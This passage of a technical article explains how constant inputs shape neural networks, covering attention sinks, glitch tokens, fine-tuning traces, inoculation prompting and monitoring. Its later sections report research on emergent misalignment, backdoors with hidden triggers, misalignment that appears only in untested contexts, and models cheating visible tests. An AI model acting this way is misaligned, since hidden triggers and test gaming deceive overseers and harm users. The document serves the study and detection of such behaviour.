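GPT-2 and Phi-2 hardly changed either, and one of the OLMo 2 models had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. A large, constant activation is therefore not necessarily important, just as a large weight on a constant input isn't necessarily important. In three older Gemma models, the massive activations appeared only with the beginning-of-sequence token, and leaving that token out increased perplexity in every Gemma model tested.

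The added keys and values also worked less well than in the original experiment. They shrank the massive activations in GPT-2, but the model did worse on a test of common sense. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. This is not too surprising, since gradient descent also left a disguised bias in simple units that had a bias term.

### Biases and switches

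Barbero and colleagues think the more specific purpose of sinks is to limit how much tokens mix. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' activations can become too similar to be useful. A head can avoid blending by attending to a token whose value is close to zero, because the head then adds almost nothing. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value was the smallest they measured.

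If this account is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. Small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had practically no sinks, and sinks were more common in models trained on longer sequences, although every model processed 5 billion tokens in total. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave more than 80% of their attention to the first token was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

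They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence token. This fits their account, but it's weaker evidence than the training runs because Gemma depends on the token, so removing it could disturb the model in other ways.

The mixing account and the bias account describe different parts of the formula for a head's output. The first token's value v₀ is a constant that the head adds, like a bias term on its output. Its key helps determine the weight a, and so how well another token must match the query before the head responds to it. This is more like a bias term that sets a ReLU unit's activation threshold. If v₀ is near zero, as in the apostrophe head, the first token affects only the threshold. Sun and colleagues measured a sizeable constant addition in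 Llama 2 7B, so the first token seems to have both effects in that model.

A model with another way to switch off its heads shouldn't need a sink. Peng and colleagues tested gated attention, in which a learned gate can shrink a head's output directly. In billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, the gated version had a sink measure of 0.51% and averaged 54.55% on six tasks, compared with 54.11% and 52.26% for the ordinary version. A third version, which reserves some activations for the first position and the rest for all other tokens, had a higher sink measure (71.27%) and did about as well on the tasks as the gated one (54.60%). Sinks are therefore one way to switch off heads, but models can do without them.

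A trained model can also work when the first token's state varies. In *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026), the first token attends to the whole prompt at one chosen layer, which it never could during training. Its activations are normally almost identical for every prompt. After the change, they varied enough that they could be used to identify the right prompt out of 500 up to 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B. Other tokens' attention to the first token fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

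Average accuracy rose in all six settings tested, by 1.2 to 4.7 points over the same prompts without the change. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark by its accuracy on a tenth of the questions, so the gains show that some variation in this constant helps, but not that every variation would. The model's own attention also produced the new activations, which probably kept them closer to what later layers can handle than deleting the token would.

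### Tokens that never occur in training

A model looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of learned numbers per token. This is the same as having one input per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the token that is present and 0 for all others. A token that never occurs in training is then an input that is always zero, and the weights in its row are frozen, like the first-layer weights on an MNIST pixel that is always blank.

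Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and often from different data. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and keeps the intermediate tokens. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it was a step towards " TheNitromeFan", but ordinary text rarely contains the shorter token by itself.

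Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some long tokens in the StarCoder2 models to one document that repeated a string of dummy Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Developers deliberately reserve other unused tokens for later fine-tuning.

When one of these tokens appears in a prompt, the model may make up an unrelated answer or produce garbled text, so people call them glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo call them "under-trained" because some occur a few times in training and developers seldom publish the counts.

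### How the weights of unused tokens still move

Weight decay can shrink the embeddings of unused tokens from their starting values. Land and Bartolo found that the result depended on how each developer applied it. OLMo version 1 had no weight decay, and the embeddings of its unused tokens were not near zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, and those of unused tokens were near zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied decay only to weights in use at a given step, which left unused embeddings small but not close to zero.

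A shrunken embedding can still be harmful. Normalisation rescales the activations before the first layer, so it can bring a tiny random embedding up to ordinary size. The result stays small only if the embedding is small compared with the number added in the normalisation formula to avoid dividing by zero.

The model also has a table of output weights, which it uses to score every token as a possible next token. These weights do get a gradient. For a token that is never the right answer, plain gradient descent changes them at each prediction by

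−η × p × h,

where η is the step size, p is the probability that the model gave the token, and h is the list of final activations. All the unused tokens therefore move in similar directions, away from the average of h.

Land and Bartolo suggest that h has a constant component and that these tokens have strongly negative weights on it, so their scores are always low. Most of the models they studied have no bias term in this layer, so the weights on the constant component act as a hidden bias.

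Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use one table for both input embeddings and output weights. In these models, the embedding of a token that never appears in the training text still changes throughout training. The result that unused embeddings stay frozen applies fully only when the tables are separate and there is no weight decay.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo use these effects to find under-trained tokens without access to the training data:

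1. They convert each token to text and back, and set aside those that no text produces and those that contain only part of a character.
2. They rank the rest. If the tables are separate, they usually look for the shortest input embeddings. If there is one table, they look for rows that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.
3. They take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

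On OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the method's ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in training. Testing the top 2% of the ranking confirmed 175 of the 191 tokens found by testing the entire vocabulary.

Every model tested had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The number depends heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same dataset as the model, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 used nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 178. The confirmed count also depends on how well a model handles rare tokens. Gemma 2B had 3,161 and Gemma 7B had 800, although they share a tokenizer.

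### Repair without changing the weights

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) keeps a troublesome token from reaching the model by replacing it with other tokens that spell the same characters. For example, "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a single token that made one model describe a fort-building game. Splitting it into normal tokens restored a relevant answer. This method keeps the token's input, which was always zero in training, at zero instead of correcting its weight.

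Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens in two models. This fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for instance, also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". Their method instead changes only the glitch token. It searches in advance for possible replacements, tests up to eight of them in full prompts, and keeps the best one only if it passes a separate set of checks.

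Across ten models, this method fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens and broke no normal ones, since it doesn't change prompts without a glitch token. The best earlier method, which adds trained parameters to the model, fixed 70.73%. On tasks containing glitch tokens, such as copying text and completing code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

The 85.10% figure doesn't measure how many tokens absent from training the method would fix. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and 12% to 20% of each vocabulary fails at least one of these tests. That is far more than Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, and it must include many tokens that are common in training but hard to spell. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that the model couldn't repeat, the method fixed 82.2% of them. The method couldn't repair 5% of the glitch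 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B because they had no replacement made of normal tokens, mostly because they were single bytes or other short pieces.

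## What every fine-tuning example has in common

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a skill, a style or some new facts. The examples usually share some property, such as being about baking, being in Spanish or starting with the same instruction. That property varied in the model's original training but is constant throughout fine-tuning. Nothing in the examples then trains the model to apply what it learns only when the property is present, so the change can also show up in text that has nothing to do with the examples.

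### Why the change spreads to unrelated text

Take one unit that receives a list of activations h, and suppose that h is the same on every fine-tuning example. As with any constant input, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. On some other text with activations h′, the unit's sum therefore changes by

(change on the fine-tuning examples) × (h·h′) ÷ (h·h),

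where h·h′ means multiplying matching activations and adding up the products. Suppose h·h is 10, of which 6 comes from activations that are the same in all text and 4 from activations that respond to baking and are zero elsewhere. Then 60% of the change carries over to a text about tax law. A change limited to baking would fit the examples equally well, and so would one that applied everywhere. In a real model h varies, and this calculation covers only its constant part.

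Many of the experiments below use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so for an input h the layer computes Wh + BAh instead of Wh. In the smallest version, Ah is a single number and B is a single vector, so LoRA adds a multiple of B. If Ah is nearly the same for every text, LoRA adds nearly the same vector every time.

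A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations at some layer, whatever the text, so it is a set of bias terms. A LoRA that adds almost the same vector everywhere also acts as a bias, but the bias is hidden because the LoRA has no bias term and has to produce the constant from the activations.

### Reading the subject from five tokens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for such constants in 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about baking a cake. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six on a game in which the model hints at a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

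The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. To interpret the average, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the token an activation resembles. They also used it as a steering vector and looked at what the model wrote.

The tokens identified for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the model was steered, its joke about a barista included a "cozy cat coffee". Across the kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning subject.

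Early tokens are a good place to look because the model has little context there to indicate what the text is about. In models that put the same special token first, the difference at that token is the same for every text. Later positions generally carried less information about the subject.

To measure how much the differences reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had trained on. The agent could also send a few questions to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means the agent identified the broad subject, and higher grades require specific details.

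| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agents that weren't given activation differences did well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly discuss their game. For five of the false facts on two base models, the researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with the model before any chat training. The agent's grades were about the same, although this difference also included everything the model had learned from chat training.

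Broad chat training by itself left little or no trace, as we'd expect if the trace comes from what the examples share. Fine-tuning on a broader but still limited field left weaker traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary ones. Researchers often build such models to test whether they can detect hidden behaviour, and a method that succeeds on them may only be detecting what the training examples share.

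The trace also appears in the output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for every possible next token, and the differences reveal the fine-tuning subject even on unrelated text. When a model had been trained on two subjects, the method could separate them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts Minder's method to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. It also estimates how the average difference would change the final layer, because a direction in a middle layer may not resemble the tokens it eventually promotes.

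### Removing the constant and mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues suspected that the constant was a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it from three models. They replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the average difference with the original model's activations for the same text. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the constant had been helping there. On unrelated text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the constant had been making their predictions worse. The loss rose slightly in the Gemma model, but replacing other directions in that model had a similar effect.

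For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with differences between two real activations of the original model. These differences had almost no effect in the other two models. The researchers avoided random directions because later layers may not respond to them, which would make almost any other direction look important.

Adding unrelated text to the training data, on which the model's predictions should stay the same, is a remedy that follows from the calculation with h and h′. A change that applies everywhere raises the loss on that text, so minimizing the loss favors a change limited to baking. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agents' average grade was never above 2.

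The drawback was that the models learned the false facts less well. This was worst in Llama 3.2 1B, where 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the trace. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because learning a fact is itself a change that should carry over to other text. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, and the models again learned the facts less well.

However, mixing can tie what the model learned from the narrow examples to their context instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*. They looked at emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful advice or praise Nazis in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, then asked it general questions.

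GPT-4o fine-tuned on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% without that instruction and 31.2% with it.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on these examples gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip. An evaluator who doesn't know the training data would have little reason to ask about fishing.

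### One vector instead of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning sometimes has surprisingly general effects. If a model always chooses the riskier of two options in training, it may later describe itself as a risk-taker, although no example mentioned risk. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a single added vector can reproduce several such effects. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

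- In the risk task, the model always chooses the risky option, or always the safe one, and must then say which kind of chooser it is.
- In the location task, it learns distances and directions from a city with a code name such as "City 12345", and must then name the real city and answer questions about it.
- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a function with a random name, and must then describe the function.
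- In the backdoor task, it chooses the risky option only when a trigger is in the prompt, and must then report that it has such a trigger.

On every task except the backdoor task, LoRA in one well-chosen layer did at least as well as LoRA in every layer. The researchers then recorded the vectors that the one-layer LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Its rank was 64, so these vectors could have spanned up to 64 independent directions. But on the first three tasks, nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The LoRA had therefore learned one direction, whose strength and sign could vary, and it added that direction even to unrelated text.

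A steering vector extracted from the LoRA worked on the function task, but less well and less reliably than the LoRA. A steering vector trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on those three tasks. For the risk task, the tokens closest to the "safe" direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

The location and function tasks need a qualification because Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name, so when it applied was the researchers' choice rather than a result of training. They added it at the last token of every prompt only in the risk and backdoor tasks. For functions, new training runs also produced vectors that pointed in rather different directions, which suggests the examples don't determine a single vector.

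The backdoor task seems to need a condition, because the model must behave differently when the trigger is present. Yet the same vector, added to every prompt, gave nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. A possible explanation is that it changes the last token's query in the attention formula. The score of token j becomes

(query + fixed change)·(key of token j).

If the fixed change matches the trigger's key, the last token attends to the trigger when it is present and otherwise behaves much as before. Restoring the original queries made the backdoor ineffective, which supports this explanation. A constant in one layer can therefore have an effect that depends on the input, because later layers multiply it by values that vary. The other half of the task was to report having a trigger, and the model failed at this, doing worse than the original model. LoRA failed too, so this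 doesn't show that a vector is less capable than LoRA.

Constant vectors can also improve performance on difficult tasks. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1% correct to 70%, compared with 74% for LoRA and 76% for training all the weights. A model specialised in maths went from 29% to 80%, compared with 85% for LoRA and 86% for training all the weights. They conclude that the models already had the necessary skills. The reward also required a particular answer format, so part of the rise from 1% may come from learning that format.

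### Inoculation prompting

If training doesn't distinguish between a general change in the model and one that depends on a property all the examples share, developers can try to influence the result by adding a shared property of their own. Two groups published the same method for this in 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction to show an unwanted trait to every training example, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

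In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in lower-case Spanish.

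The same method reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" rarely gave misaligned answers when it was removed, although they still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a later replication on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, found that misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts. It also found that some protection remained when the prompt was present.

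*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four other settings. In one, every training example solved a programming problem by cheating, with code that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four training prompts that asked for such code, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. In the other three settings, the method also reduced flattery, insults and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

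According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, and has started using the method to train Claude.

### Does the prompt act like a constant input?

The prompt is in every training example, so we can treat it as an input that is always 1 in training and 0 in use. Suppose the model starts with none of an unwanted trait and needs 10 units of it to fit the training examples. Without a prompt, the bias term has to supply all 10. With an irrelevant prompt, whose weight starts at zero, gradient descent divides the 10 equally between the bias term and the prompt's weight, so 5 remain when we remove the prompt.

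The content of a fixed prompt affects whether it helps, although this account implies that any fixed prompt would. Tan and colleagues found that for insecure code, a placebo about writing code for users didn't help, even though it closely resembled an effective prompt that mentioned errors in the code. An unrelated string of symbols didn't help either. In Wichers's experiments, prompts such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse than prompts that asked for cheating.

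We can repair the account by giving the prompt a starting weight. A language model already understands instructions, so a fitting prompt may produce 9 units of the trait before any fine-tuning. Only 1 unit is then left to learn, and removing the prompt leaves 0.5. Wichers and colleagues derive a more general formula:

trait gained without the prompt = k × (trait level in the training data − level that the prompt produces before training),

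where k is the fraction of the learned change that remains without the prompt. In the example, k is 0.5. If k is close to 1, an irrelevant prompt does almost nothing, but a fitting one still works, because it leaves little to learn.

Wichers and colleagues measured k in GPT-4.1 mini for eight traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and it was consistently close to 1. In that experiment, the division between prompt and general change mattered little, and the prompt's existing meaning accounted for nearly all of the effect. Across four other comparisons, prompts that produced more of a trait before training also tended to suppress it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

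Tan and colleagues created a starting weight artificially by first teaching a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob." They then used that sentence as an inoculation prompt, and it worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so a learned association isn't always enough.

Some prompts fit the formula poorly. The prompts that asked one model to cheat produced no cheating before training, yet they worked. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

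Irrelevant prompts aren't always harmless either. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven experiments from the two papers. In five of them, fixed sentences about topics such as Venus or honey suppressed some of the traits, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. One of the five used the setting where Wichers had found k close to 1, but with a different model and about six times as many examples. The suppression grew with the number of examples, which may explain part of the disagreement.

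The linear account also predicts that a fixed prompt will weaken traits it doesn't mention, because those traits also become partly tied to the prompt. Riché and Warncke saw this in most of their experiments. Using thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed prompt usually restored the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted one as well. The account fits other results less well. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better, and elsewhere an irrelevant prompt suppressed the unwanted trait but not the wanted one. Riché and Warncke used one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

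They conclude that inoculation works mainly by suppressing the trait it describes, and partly by tying everything to a fixed prompt. They also point out that if a prompt asks for exactly what the examples contain, the model already fits them and learns hardly anything. This keeps the unwanted trait low, but it also keeps the model from learning what training was meant to teach.

### When the trait comes back

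When training ties a trait to a prompt, using the prompt again can bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" on data in which a small number of answers matched Hitler's biography. When tested without this prompt, seven models gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

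Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. This fits the idea that the newly learned weights respond partly to the prompt's words rather than its meaning. But the results varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

The effect is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. This may be one reason for the better results in Anthropic's production training.

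In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt. They take a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, pair them with many different ordinary prompts, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training data. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In six experiments, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and more of the wanted trait on average, even when the clean examples were only 5% of the original data. Much of the problem returned when examples with the unwanted trait slipped into the clean set, so that set has to be reliable.

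Another option is to replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it while training a second LoRA on the real data, and then discard the frozen one. Because the frozen LoRA supplies the trait during training, the second is under less pressure to learn it.

This method also works for traits that a prompt can't produce, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it, or a cipher the model doesn't know. In its simplest form, it left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, because there was no training prompt for a user to imitate. But it preserved less of the wanted trait, and the averages over nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better it is overall.

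## How to find and remove dependence on constant inputs

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal dependence on a constant input, because the test data usually contain the same constant. Other checks can reveal it, but each misses some cases. The easiest is to search the training data for anything that never varies.

### Auditing the training data

A column is constant if its smallest and largest values are equal. Comparing these values is safer than checking for zero variance, because rounding can make the computed variance of a constant column slightly positive. The check has to use the data exactly as the network receives them, since preprocessing or setting examples aside for testing can make a column constant. Counting how many examples differ from a column's most common value also helps, because the effect of an input that differs in only three of a million examples is nearly as poorly determined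 as that of a constant input.

This check misses combinations. To find those, compute the covariance matrix, a square table with each column's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of columns elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue of zero means an unvarying direction, and the matching eigenvector gives the weights of the combination. For the columns that mark men and women, with equal numbers of each, the matrix is

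| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Women | −0.25 | 0.25 |

and the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 weights the two columns equally, so their sum is constant.

A zero eigenvalue can also result from having fewer examples than columns, and then the direction will probably vary in new data. Eigenvalues close to zero are harder to judge because their size depends on the units of measurement, and there may be no clear gap between small eigenvalues and zero. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 of the 784 directions in MNIST account for 95% of the variance, so the other 631 account for the remaining 5%.

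Checking the eigenvalues also finds only weighted sums that are constant. Suppose a dataset stores wind direction as a cosine and a sine. The squares of the two columns always add up to 1, but if all directions are equally common, both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the check misses this constraint. The network has never received a pair such as (0, 0), which a broken sensor might send.

Neither check can find unrecorded constants, such as the season in the electricity example, because there is no column to examine and the recorded columns can vary normally. To find them, we have to ask where and in which months people collected the data, which devices and software they used, and who supplied the labels. These conditions are worth adding as columns even if they have only one value, because monitoring software can then detect when they change.

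### Auditing the weights

The data audit shows which weights training could not determine, but not how large they are. To gauge their size, we can measure the share of a layer's squared weights that lies in directions in which the inputs don't vary. For example, a layer might have two units and three inputs: x, the men's column and the women's column.

| | Weight on x | Weight on men | Weight on women |
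|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

The unvarying direction, scaled to length 1, is u = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The dot product of u with the weights is 10/√2 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, so the squares are 50 and 0. The squared weights sum to 53 for unit 1 and 22 for unit 2, or 75 in total. The share of squared weight along u is therefore 50/75, or 67%, all of it from unit 1. Unit 2 has sizeable weights on both columns, but they measure the difference between men and women, which the data do determine.

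Random weights would give a share of about one third here, because the data are constant along one of the three directions. For the 67 blank pixels in MNIST, the share would be 67/784, or 8.5%. A share well above the level for random weights suggests that training has stored a constant in the weights. This constant equals a unit's weight along u times the fixed value of the data along u. Unit 1 therefore has a disguised bias of 10/√2 × 1/√2 = 5.

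The same audit works on hidden layers if we record their activations on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues use a matrix of average products instead of covariances. This requires adding an activation that is always 1, because otherwise an activation that is always 3 would look like a direction with a large eigenvalue. In practice, hidden activations give small eigenvalues rather than zero ones, so we must choose a cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues call choosing it an open problem, and suggest that the variation between models trained on the same task from different random seeds could set the scale.

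The undetermined weights' share of a layer's total doesn't reliably show whether they are harmful. The share may be small only because the layer's other weights grew, which leaves the undetermined ones just as sensitive as before. Even a large share may be harmless, because later layers may cancel the effect or real inputs may never vary in that direction.

### Changing the constant on purpose

A behavioural test sets z to other values, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much the output changes, without inspecting the weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a test that modifies individual examples in this way a contrastive evaluation.

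The test values should be ones that could occur in use, including whatever code the software records for a missing reading. For sensor 1 of the engine data, the subsets in which it varies suggest a range. A manufacturer's specification can also supply one. The effect can depend on the other inputs, so we need to run the test on many examples and report the largest change as well as the average.

Changing one constant at a time can miss a joint effect. Suppose two inputs are always 3 and a network contains the unit

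max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 7).

The unit still outputs 0 when either input alone is raised to 4, but it outputs 1 when both are. Twenty constant inputs form 190 pairs, which is usually few enough to test, but larger groups soon become too numerous.

We also can't run the test on an unrecorded condition, because there is nothing to edit. We'd have to collect or simulate examples from another season or hospital. The test also measures only the model's response, not whether that response is right.

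### Comparing models with different random starts

If the training data don't determine part of a model, retraining the model with a different random seed may give a different result. The seed test consists of training several copies with different seeds, confirming that they do equally well on ordinary test data, and comparing them on data from changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

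One of their examples is a constant input in all but name. A standard model of an epidemic tracks the number of infected people, I, and of people who can still catch the disease, S, in a population of N:

change in I per day = βIS/N − I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost nobody has had the disease, so S/N stays close to 1 and I grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But once S/N starts to fall, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

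They found the same pattern in large networks. Fifty image classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

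In another of their experiments, ten models that detect eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. A column marking that camera type would have been 0 for every training image.

Later work has found larger gaps. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser on audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so frozen random weights can't explain the difference. The seed could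 affect only the order of the examples and which units the training program temporarily switched off.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. They chose training strings on which two rules always gave the same answer: whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal, and whether the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation data. On strings like ")(", where the rules disagree, most models followed one rule or the other. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but a few trained without it looked only at the first bracket.

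Li and colleagues could usually use a model's attention patterns on ordinary strings alone to predict that it would follow the nesting rule. This approach would be very useful for detecting dependence on a constant input, because it needs no examples from after the input changes. But they knew both candidate rules in advance, which developers of a real system often don't.

Models trained with different seeds normally disagree to some extent, so their disagreement needs to be compared with a baseline. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that smaller models diverged during training and never converged again. A typical pair of D'Amour's image classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of certain objects and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings, and that increase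 is the evidence for underspecification.

The seed test is good at finding frozen weights but poor at finding disguised biases. In the running example, if b starts at 0 and w at w₀, gradient descent ends with

w = 3 + 0.1w₀.

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the final weights have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Every copy of the model therefore raises its output by about 3 when z rises by 1, so the copies agree closely even if the right answer hasn't changed. If z were always 0 during training instead, w would keep its starting value and the copies would differ ten times as much. Varying the seed, the optimiser and the size of the starting weights would catch more cases than varying the seed alone, but the behavioural test finds the weight of 3 directly.

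### Alerts and detectors for a model in use

No audit can list every future change, so a deployed model also needs monitoring. For a recorded constant, the monitoring program only has to store the training value and raise an alert when a different one arrives. For a combination of inputs that stayed constant, it stores the equation, such as men + women = 1, and for an input that barely varied, it stores the range.

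These alerts rarely go off by mistake. If new examples come from the same source as n training examples, the chance that all n share a value and the next one has a different one is at most 1 in n + 1. With 60,000 training examples, that is at most 1 in 60,001 for each column. An alert doesn't mean the output is wrong, but the behavioural test will already have shown how strongly the model responds to that input.

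For an unrecorded condition, there's no field to check. The usual alternative is a detector that compares the network's activations with those from training. *ViM* (2022) introduced one that measures how far an activation lies outside the space that the training data mostly occupy. It first finds the directions in which the last hidden layer's activations vary most. Whatever part of a new activation lies outside those directions is the residual. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out the remaining steps:

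1. Divide the average highest logit on the training data by the average length of the residual. Call the result α.
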